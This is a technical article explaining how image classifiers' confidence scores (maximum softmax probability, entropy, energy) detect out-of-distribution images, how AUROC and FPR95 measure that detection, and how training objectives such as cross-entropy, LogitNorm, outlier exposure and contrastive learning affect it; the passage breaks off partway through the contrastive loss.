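# How training objectives affect confidence scores for detecting out-of-distribution images

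## Confidence scores and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an image shows none of the classes an image classifier learned in training. A classifier that learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign one of those ten labels to any picture, even a chair or random noise, because its output has no option for "none of these". Engineers therefore reject an image when the classifier's confidence in its label is low. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives two cases where failing to reject an image could do harm: a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar emergency scene, and a food-sorting line where foreign material, possibly an allergen, turns up.

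The method works only if unfamiliar images get lower confidence than familiar ones. That may depend on whether the network learned to process images from labels, by comparing images with one another, or by filling in hidden parts of them. Testing this requires an exact definition of confidence and a way of counting a detector's mistakes, and either choice can change which model performs best.

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows a class the classifier learned and is the kind of image it was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of those classes. For an animal classifier, a photograph of a car is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a blurred photograph of a dog is not OOD, since the right answer is still "dog".

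### From image to score

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which is most of the network, turns the image x into a vector of numbers z, called the features. The head, usually a single linear layer with weights W and offsets b, turns the features into one number per class:

f(x) = Wz + b

These numbers are the logits. They can have any size and either sign, and the largest one marks the predicted class. The softmax function then converts the logits of the K classes into probabilities that add up to one:

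pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Three common confidence scores come straight out of these quantities:

- maximum softmax probability: MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ
- entropy: H(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ
- energy: E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

A high MSP, a low entropy or a low energy suggests that an image is ID. Flipping the signs of entropy and energy makes higher values suggest an ID image for all three scores. All three are post-hoc detectors, which use the finished model without retraining it and need no examples of OOD images.

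*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced MSP as a baseline for this task. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, which is absurd if read as a probability. But most real digits scored even higher, so a threshold could separate them from the noise fairly well. A confidence score is therefore useful for detection if it ranks images well, even if it isn't a believable probability.

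Entropy adds information about how the remaining probability is spread. The probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are about 0.67 and 0.95 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). In practice the extra information often matters little, because when the top probability is close to one, little probability remains and entropy gives nearly the same information as MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals log K minus the entropy and therefore ranks images exactly as entropy does. Its results closely matched those of MSP.

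*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) also reports that entropy did not significantly beat MSP on ordinary networks, whose outputs are overconfident. Entropy did clearly improve on MSP for networks trained with a different loss, IsoMax, which leaves the output probabilities much more spread out. So the best score can depend on the training objective, even among models that are all trained with labels.

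Energy differs from both softmax scores in a more basic way. For example, a three-class classifier might output logits of (5, 1, 0) for one image and (10, 6, 5) for another.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy (nats) | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 0.13 | −5.02 |
| (10, 6, 5) | 0.976 | 0.13 | −10.02 |

The second set of logits is the first with 5 added to each. Adding 5 multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by the same factor, exp(5), which cancels. MSP and entropy therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on the logits' overall level, so it drops by 5.

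Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who proposed energy as a detection score for ordinary classifiers, write the relation as an identity:

log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ

For the first image this is −0.02 = −5.02 + 5, and for the second it is −0.02 = −10.02 + 10. ID images tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two partly cancels the difference between ID and OOD images. Liu and colleagues give a real example. A classifier of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck) gave one of its own test images an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99. The energies were −11.19 for the test image and −7.11 for the house number, far enough apart for a threshold to separate them.

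One pair of images is weak evidence. The level of the logits helps only if training has made it higher for ID images than for OOD ones. Liu and colleagues argue that it should be higher, because they think energy reflects how common an input is in the training data. Their general formula also divides the logits by a temperature T, but raising T above 1 made detection worse in their tests, so they set it to 1, which removes it from the formula.

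### AUROC and FPR95

A detector accepts an image if its confidence score is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Accuracy is a poor measure of these decisions. If 99 in 100 images are ID, a detector that accepts every image is 99% accurate but detects no OOD images.

The most common measure avoids choosing a threshold at all. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID image gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen OOD image, with half credit for ties:

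AUROC = P(s_in > s_out) + ½ P(s_in = s_out)

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order leaves it unchanged. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise test, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached an AUROC of 90%, even though the average confidence on noise was 91%.

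FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. Using a single threshold chosen from ID images is closer to how an engineer would set up a detector, since ID images are available before deployment and OOD images usually are not. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) and Liu and colleagues both define the measure this way.

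FPR95 does not always refer to the same quantity, however. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs rejected. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positive class, so their "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", read literally, is this second quantity. Swapping the two classes leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the sign of the score also flips, but it can change FPR95 considerably, so comparing FPR95 values across papers requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

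Even with one definition throughout, AUROC and FPR95 can rank scores differently. The supplement to *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* gives an example in which the classifier is a WideResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD images come from Textures, a collection of close-up surface patterns.

| ID / OOD | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
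| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 / Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 84.59 | 85.82 | 71.44 | 73.99 |

On Textures, energy improves FPR95, lowering it by about six and a half points, but worsens AUROC, lowering it by more than three. The same happens on SVHN, a set of house numbers. When the classifier is trained on CIFAR-100 instead, which has similar photographs but in 100 classes, the opposite happens on SVHN, where energy is slightly worse by FPR95 and better by AUROC.

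FPR95 and AUROC can disagree because FPR95 depends only on whether an OOD image passes the threshold, while AUROC also depends on how high the image ranks. On Textures, the average OOD image outranks 11.5% of ID images under MSP and 14.8% under energy (one minus AUROC). A rejected OOD image can outrank at most 5% of ID images, because the threshold accepts the other 95%. The wrongly accepted texture images therefore outranked, on average, at most about 19% of ID images under MSP but at least 23% under energy. Fewer textures got past the energy threshold, but those that did were harder to tell from real CIFAR-10 images.

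The same improvement can also look much larger by one of the two measures than by the other. Averaged over six OOD test sets with CIFAR-10 as ID, using energy instead of MSP cut FPR95 from 51.04 to 33.01 but raised AUROC by only about one point, from 90.90 to 91.88. A reader could fairly conclude from FPR95 alone that energy is far superior to MSP, or from AUROC alone that it is a slight refinement. Krumpl and colleagues report mainly AUROC, so their comparisons of training methods reflect the ranking as a whole more than performance at any one threshold.

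### Near-OOD and far-OOD test sets

A detector's results also depend on how much the OOD images resemble the training classes. Near-OOD images resemble them closely; far-OOD images differ from them plainly. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used benchmark, drew the line by the kind of change involved. Its near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in which objects they show, while its far-OOD sets also look obviously different in style. Zhang and colleagues revised the benchmark, and their groups are now the usual ones:

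| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Places365 contains scenes. ImageNet-1K, the field's standard large dataset, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes. Tiny ImageNet is a separate dataset of small images, also with 200 classes.

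SSB-hard contains 49,000 images in 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. According to *probly* (2026), these are the classes most easily confused with the ID classes. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a set of 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues picked by hand because earlier test sets contained ID objects by mistake. The far-OOD test sets include iNaturalist, which shows plant species outside the 1,000 classes, and OpenImage-O, a varied selection from the Open Images collection.

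Krumpl and colleagues use the same five sets for ImageNet-1K and add three more: MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) as "extreme" OOD, and a group of synthetic images that come with NINCO and imitate faults such as a broken sensor. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a newer, harder test that takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. Its lowest FPR95 across all pairings of a model with one of 21 post-hoc detectors was 64.4%, so even the best pairing classified almost two thirds of the OOD images as in-distribution.

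Zhang and colleagues divided the test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. For CIFAR, they sorted by content. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD because they show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and datasets of digits, textures and scenes are far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD detection is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction, so the difference shouldn't count as a discovery. Comparing how much a change in the model or the score affects detection in each group is more informative.

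The results for ordinary classifiers trained on labels serve as a baseline. All figures are AUROC in percent. The network is a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K and the smaller ResNet-18 for the other datasets.

| ID dataset | MSP, near | MSP, far | Energy, near | Energy, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 90.73 | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 80.91 | 79.77 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 82.50 | 90.86 |
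| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 85.23 | 75.89 | 89.47 |

On ImageNet-1K, replacing MSP with energy adds more than four points on far-OOD images but nothing on near-OOD ones. An average over both groups would hide this difference. In the CIFAR-100 row, both scores do worse on the far group than on the near one, so images labeled "far" because they look plainly different to a person are not always easier for a detector.

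### Training objectives and the need for a head

All of these baselines use networks trained on labeled images. A training objective is the loss function that a model is trained to reduce, and the objectives for image encoders fall into three main families.

Supervised training uses labelled images and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This trains the encoder and head together, so the model produces class logits from the start.

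Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give the two copies similar features and other images different ones. Self-distillation, a related method, trains the network so that its output for one altered copy matches the output of a slowly updated version of itself for another, without comparing them with other images.

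Masked image modelling (MIM) hides part of each image and trains the network to predict the hidden patches from the visible ones. Masked autoencoders, a well-known version described in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), hide a large fraction of the image.

Contrastive learning, self-distillation and MIM use no labels, so models trained in these ways have no class logits. Their output layers serve the training task. SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, puts a small network called a projector after the encoder and computes its loss on the projector's output. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) explains that features taken from before the projector usually give better results. In a masked autoencoder, the decoder reconstructs hidden patches rather than predicting classes. MSP, entropy and energy are undefined for all these models until someone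 adds a classification head and trains it on labelled ID images.

The simplest way to do that is to train a linear probe, which involves discarding the projector or decoder, freezing the encoder's weights, and training a single linear layer on the labels. Zhang and colleagues did this to test DINOv2, a large self-distillation model, and Krumpl and colleagues likewise added a classification head trained on labels to their contrastive encoders. Fine-tuning instead trains the encoder on the labels along with the head, so its features may end up very different from those the original objective produced.

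The confidence score of a "contrastive" or "masked" model depends partly on supervised training, and the classification head can have a large effect on it. Suppose a head gives one image the logits (4.2, 4, 4) and another (5, 0, 0). Their energies are −5.17 and −5.01, so the first image, with the lower energy, counts as slightly more familiar. Doubling every weight and offset in the head, which is roughly what longer training or weaker regularisation could do, changes the logits to (8.4, 8, 8) and (10, 0, 0) and the energies to −9.25 and −10.00. The second image now counts as more familiar, even though the encoder, the predicted classes and the classifier's accuracy are unchanged.

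Comparisons that avoid the added head have a related problem, because they may have to score different objectives in different ways. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) tested four objectives that use labels. Triplet loss only arranges features by distance and yields no logits, so they scored that model by the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training image. They scored the others by MSP or entropy, and therefore describe their results as comparisons of an objective together with its scoring rule. Giving every encoder a linear head trained by the same recipe removes that mismatch, though the recipe may still suit one encoder's features better than another's.

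## What supervised training does to logits and confidence

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows which changes to the logits lower it. For an image whose correct class is c, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −f_c + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to fₖ gives exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), which is just pₖ. The term −f_c contributes −1, for the correct class only. So

∂L/∂fₖ = pₖ − tₖ

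where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training step moves the logits the opposite way, raising the first and lowering the other two. The gradient shrinks as p_c approaches one but never reaches zero, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly one.

### Why the logits keep growing

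Training can also lower the loss without changing any prediction. If every logit of an image is multiplied by a factor s, the loss changes with s at the rate

dL/ds = Σₖ pₖfₖ − f_c

where the probabilities are those of the scaled logits. The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it can't exceed the largest one. If the classifier already gets the image right, f_c is the largest logit and the rate is negative, so scaling up always helps. Doubling the logits (5, 1, 0) to (10, 2, 0) cuts the loss from 0.025 to 0.0004 and raises MSP from 0.976 to 0.9996.

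Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* and tested it on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the average norm (length) of the logit vector grew both for CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN house numbers, which the network never trained on. OOD images pass through the same weights, so their logits grow too. In the finished network, the average norm was about 17% higher for CIFAR-10 (12.80) than for SVHN (10.91), but softmax confidence was close to one for most images from both datasets.

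Since f(x) = Wz + b, the logits can grow if either the head's weights or the features grow. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) splits the features into a length ‖z‖ and a direction ẑ. Ignoring b, the logits are then ‖z‖Wẑ, so a longer feature vector, like a larger factor s, raises the confidence without changing the predicted class.

The feature norm could therefore serve as a detection score by itself. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that cross-entropy forces feature vectors to be large during training, and that unseen images often get shorter ones. Its method scores an image by the norm at the block of layers that best separates training images from artificially altered ones. The paper also notes that unrecognisable or adversarial images can activate a network's filters,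 so a large norm doesn't guarantee that an image is familiar.

### Confidence far from the training images

The loss makes logits grow. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the architecture is a separate cause of overconfidence. A ReLU network applies the function max(0, t) between its linear layers. This function consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are f(x) = Vx + u for some fixed V and u.

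The proof multiplies an input x by a growing factor α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so beyond some α the input αx stays in a single region. In that region, each logit changes linearly with α. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, so MSP tends to one. The theorem holds for almost every x under the very weak condition that no two classes have identical rows in V.

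Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this. The softmax alone isn't the cause, because a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, gives nearly equal probabilities far from the data. Using energy as the score doesn't prevent the problem in general either. If the steepest slope is positive, the largest logit grows without limit and the energy falls without limit, so the input would be scored as more and more familiar.

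The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, however, because pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until their classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median scaling factor was 8.1. When they clipped the pixels to the valid range, 99.9% of the noise images still got a confidence above 95%. But a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of uniformly random pixels to the maximum, so most of these inputs were unusual, nearly white images.

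Their results for ordinary OOD images are less dramatic. All the models used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave these results:

| Test images | Mean MSP | AUROC against CIFAR-10 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 85.6 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 85.0 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 82.7 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 3.5 |

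Confidence was too high on all the OOD images, but it was still lower than on CIFAR-10 for all of them except the deliberately altered noise. Average confidence was higher on noise than on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look far more like the training data. How similar an image looks to the training images is therefore a poor guide to its softmax confidence.

### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues proposed energy partly as a remedy for this overconfidence. They describe it as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning that high-energy images are rare in the training distribution. Cross-entropy does not support a claim that strong. Adding the same amount a to all of an image's logits lowers its energy by a but, as in the earlier example, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The loss is also unchanged, because it depends only on those probabilities. Its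 gradient with respect to the logits has components pₖ − tₖ, which sum to zero, so training on this loss doesn't directly push the average logit up or down.

The amount a can differ from image to image. For example, adding one vector v to every class's weights in the head adds v·z to every logit. The new classifier has the same loss, predictions and MSP on every image, but it may rank the images by energy quite differently. When the two rankings differ, at most one can match the ranking by density, and cross-entropy doesn't favor either.

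The derivation in Liu and colleagues starts from a formula that turns energies into probabilities. That formula gives the probability of each label for a given image. A density over images would require dividing exp(−E(x)) by its total over all possible images, and cross-entropy contains no such term. They also argue that training lowers the energy of ID images, and this part largely survives. A small gradient step of size η taken directly on the logits changes the energy by about

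ΔE = η(Σₖ pₖ² − p_c)

The sum of the squared probabilities can't exceed the largest probability, so the energy of a correctly classified training image falls or stays the same. The energy of a misclassified image can rise. Lowering the energy of training images doesn't necessarily raise it for other images, as the growth of the SVHN logits shows.

The best defence of the energy score is that ordinary training makes little use of the loss's freedom to shift all of an image's logits by the same amount. For one image, the gradient for the weight vector of class k is (pₖ − tₖ)z, where pₖ is the predicted probability, tₖ is the target and z is the feature vector. These gradients sum to zero over all classes. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, therefore leaves the average of the class weight vectors at its starting value, unless weight decay is used, which shrinks the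 average towards zero. The mean logit then ends up almost the same for every image. The updates cancel exactly with or without momentum, but not with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update separately.

If the mean logit is constant, energy ranks images by how far their logits rise above the mean. That information is also in the softmax probabilities, because log pₖ differs from fₖ by the same amount for every class. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this fact in a method for rescaling logits, which subtracts the mean logit and therefore needs only the probabilities.

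Energy can still rank images differently from MSP. Take the logits (8, 7, 0) and (4, 0, 0) and subtract their means:

| Logits | Centred logits | MSP | Energy of centred logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8, 7, 0) | (3, 2, −5) | 0.73 | −3.31 |
| (4, 0, 0) | (2.67, −1.33, −1.33) | 0.96 | −2.70 |

MSP ranks the image with logits (8, 7, 0) as less familiar because its top two logits are close, while energy ranks it as more familiar because both are high. If the image is a cat that could pass for a dog, energy gives the better ranking. This would help explain why energy often detects out-of-distribution images better than MSP even though it isn't a density.

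Energy often detects OOD images better than MSP does. Switching from MSP to energy lowered average FPR95 by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and from 80.41 to 73.60 on CIFAR-100. But Liu and colleagues also report results that make density an unlikely explanation for the gain. They compared energy with JEM, a classifier trained to model the density of images as well as their labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID, JEM's likelihood reached an AUROC of 67% on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, while the energy of an ordinary classifier reached 91% and 87%. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ, but if energy worked because it resembled density, it should not so easily beat an explicit model of density.

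Energy's advantage over MSP also depends on the model. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) tested two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, with ImageNet-1K as ID. Compared with MSP, energy raised the average AUROC from 88.26 to 93.45 on a ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 78.75 to 73.59 on a SwinV2. Both models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K labels, so labelled training on the same data doesn't determine which score is better.

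### Neural collapse

When training continues after the classifier gets every training image right, the features tend to settle into a regular pattern called neural collapse. It has four parts:

- NC1: the features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- NC2: the class means become equally long and equally spaced around their common centre. With ten classes, the cosine between any two of them is −1/9.
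- NC3: the head's weight vectors line up with the class means.
- NC4: the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

The usual measure of NC1 compares the spread of features within classes, Σ_W, with the spread between class means, Σ_B:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

Here Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. A value of zero means complete collapse.

Collapse could help detection because tight clusters leave more of the feature space empty for OOD images. Ben Ammar and colleagues also found that, in networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average feature vector of an OOD dataset became nearly perpendicular to the class means. Under NC3, and ignoring the offsets b, an image with perpendicular features gets a logit of about zero for every class, so its MSP is about 1/K, the lowest possible value. However, a dataset's average can be perpendicular to the class means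 even if many of its images are not.

The NECO detection score measures how much of a feature vector's length lies along the main directions of the ID features. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO had a higher AUROC than MSP on SVHN (88.57 versus 77.30) but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (70.26 versus 75.35). CIFAR-10's near-OOD photographs of animals and vehicles probably share many of these directions with the ID classes.

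The same shrinking is the basis for the argument that collapse harms detection. If a network maps many different images to one point, an OOD image may land there too, and no score computed from the features or logits can tell it apart. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) attributes this argument to Van Amersfoort and colleagues, but reports better detection when collapse happened much sooner, which it achieved by scaling every feature vector to length one during training. Over 15 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, the mean AUROC on SVHN was 93.8% after 60 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 91.5% for standard models after 350 epochs. The worst model improved more, from 87.7% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-100 the mean rose by only 0.6 points.

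These gains were measured with a score that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, so they may not carry over to MSP or energy. The link with collapse is also weaker than the correlation over the whole of training suggests. AUROC rose as the class means became more evenly spaced, with a correlation of −0.894 between AUROC and the measure of unevenness, but there was no correlation between epochs 150 and 350. Much of the overall pattern may reflect the fact that both quantities improve as a network learns. In a later version of the work, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) stress a different mechanism, in which normalisation frees the feature norms from the constraints of collapse and so preserves more information in the features.

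Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested how neural collapse affects detection with the energy score. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and inserted extra layers, with fixed weights that encourage collapse, between the encoder and the head. In a VGG17, a convolutional network, the fixed layers gave more collapse than trainable layers in the same place (NC1 of 0.393 against 0.498) and better detection (average FPR95 of 65.10 against 74.00 over eight OOD datasets). But the collapsed features were worse for classifying new datasets, with an error of 66.36% against 41.85% for the less collapsed features of the encoder.

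The degree of collapse seems to affect the energy score's performance, but other results in the same study show that it can't be the only factor. Using one fixed layer instead of two produced slightly more collapse (an NC1 of 0.375) but a far worse FPR95 of 87.37. In a small vision transformer, the full method improved FPR95 from 90.17 to 83.16 even though NC1 showed less collapse than in the unmodified network.

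### Changing the supervised loss

Label smoothing limits how far the correct logit rises above the others by replacing the correct class's target of 1 with a slightly smaller number and sharing the remainder equally among the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient is zero when the probabilities match these targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), about 4.5. Widening the gap further raises the loss. Because the targets still add up to one, adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the loss, just as it does without label smoothing.

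Capping confidence on ID images doesn't necessarily help detection, because it may reduce how far their confidence exceeds that of OOD images. Label smoothing also has an indirect effect, because it intensifies neural collapse, according to earlier work that Harun and colleagues cite. They used a smoothing of 0.1 in all their main models. On the unmodified ones, the energy score had an FPR95 of 94.92 for VGG17 and 97.40 for ResNet-18, when random scores would give 95. Label smoothing may have contributed to these poor results, but confirming that would require a matching model trained on ordinary labels.

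Logit normalisation, or LogitNorm, the method proposed by Wei and colleagues, removes the benefit of scaling altogether. During training it divides each logit vector by its norm and by a constant τ before applying the softmax:

L = −log [exp(f_c / (τ‖f‖)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / (τ‖f‖))]

Multiplying all the logits by s also multiplies ‖f‖ by s, so the loss stays the same. Only a change in the direction of the logit vector can lower it. At test time, MSP and energy use the original logits without this division. Averaged over six OOD datasets, a WideResNet gave these results:

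| ID dataset and score | FPR95, cross-entropy | FPR95, LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy | AUROC, LogitNorm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 49.52 | 15.65 | 91.55 | 96.91 |
| CIFAR-10, energy | 26.82 | 19.14 | 93.07 | 96.09 |
| CIFAR-100, MSP | 79.82 | 58.49 | 75.10 | 85.73 |
| CIFAR-100, energy | 70.87 | 65.46 | 81.45 | 84.84 |

LogitNorm improved both scores, but it improved MSP much more. Energy was clearly better than MSP after cross-entropy training and worse after LogitNorm. Classification accuracy was almost the same with either loss. On CIFAR-10, comparing the two losses using energy alone would have missed most of the improvement. All six OOD datasets show textures, digits or scenes, so the results provide little evidence about near-OOD images. The gains also varied between datasets of the same kind. With CIFAR-100 as ID, FPR95 fell from 67.94 to 13.93 on LSUN-Crop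 but only from 81.09 to 80.20 on Places365, although both show scenes.

LogitNorm improved detection by making ID logits larger relative to OOD logits. The logit norms were 1.48 for CIFAR-10 (ID) and 0.49 for SVHN (OOD), a threefold difference. Wei and colleagues also tried shrinking the logits by adding a penalty on their norm to ordinary cross-entropy. This reduced the norms to 1.90 for CIFAR-10 and 1.74 for SVHN, but the average FPR95 worsened to 57.62. LogitNorm's probabilities are far too low to use directly as estimates of accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.95 points, until a single temperature fitted after training reduced it to 0.41. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* reports that LogitNorm also causes features to collapse, and adds a term based on distances between features so that a wider range of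 post-hoc detectors can benefit.

Other changes to the loss use extra images that belong to none of the classes. Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real images and smoothed noise images, adding a loss term that lowers the highest class probability on the noise. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC rose from 85.0% to 97.8% on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, but fell from 85.6% to 85.0% on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10.

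Liu and colleagues instead trained the energy directly. They added this penalty to cross-entropy:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

The energy penalty is positive when an ID image has energy above the margin m_in or an outlier has energy below the margin m_out. Unlike cross-entropy, the penalty changes when all the logits shift together, so it constrains the level of the energy. After ten epochs of fine-tuning with outliers from a large collection of web images, average FPR95 with the energy score fell from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure, which uses the same extra images but trains the model to give all classes equal softmax probability on them, reached 8.53% and 58.10%. Either way of using the outliers therefore gave most of the gain on CIFAR-10, and training the energy added a smaller improvement.

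*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested these methods on a more specialised task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and the outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. Images of cars and textures were the far-OOD tests, and images of flowers were the near-OOD test. All figures are AUROC in percent.

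| Training and score | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Cross-entropy, energy | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning, energy | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |

Switching from MSP to energy without retraining barely changed the results, and made them worse on flowers, though Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. An AUROC near 40% means that flowers usually got higher confidence than the leaves the network had trained on. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class helped far more, without using any outliers. The gradient for each of those outputs is σ(fₖ) − tₖ, where σ turns a single logit into a probability. These gradients needn't sum to zero across classes, so this loss does constrain the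 level of the logits. That fits the argument about cross-entropy, though one small experiment can't show that it is the reason for the gain.

Energy fine-tuning did best on all three tests, while accuracy averaged over the classes fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah attributes the improvement to both a rearrangement of the features and a better-calibrated score. The evidence for the rearrangement is a score that does not use the head, the cosine distance from an image's features to those of its five nearest training images. On flowers, the AUROC of this distance score rose from 81% to 98%, which shows that the encoder had changed.

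But 81% was already about twice the AUROC that the paper's table gives for MSP (the text gives 58%, still much lower). The original features separated leaves from flowers fairly well, but the logits did not reflect this. Part of the gain may therefore have come from better use of information the encoder already had. Because fine-tuning changed the encoder and the head together, the experiment doesn't show how large that part was. Retraining only the head with the same outliers would give an estimate.

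## What contrastive and self-distillation training changes

Cross-entropy training needs labels to determine which logit should rise. Contrastive learning replaces the labels with a task built from the images themselves. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. For each view, the network must identify the other view of the same image among all the views in the batch.

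Early work reported large gains in OOD detection from this kind of training. Many of those gains came from scores designed for the new features, so they may not carry over to MSP, entropy or energy.

### The contrastive loss and its temperature

In SimCLR, the encoder turns a view into features z, and the projector turns z into a shorter vector u. The loss compares two views by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

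sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)

For view i, whose partner is view j, the loss is

ℓ = −log [exp(sim(uᵢ, uⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ)], with k ≠ i

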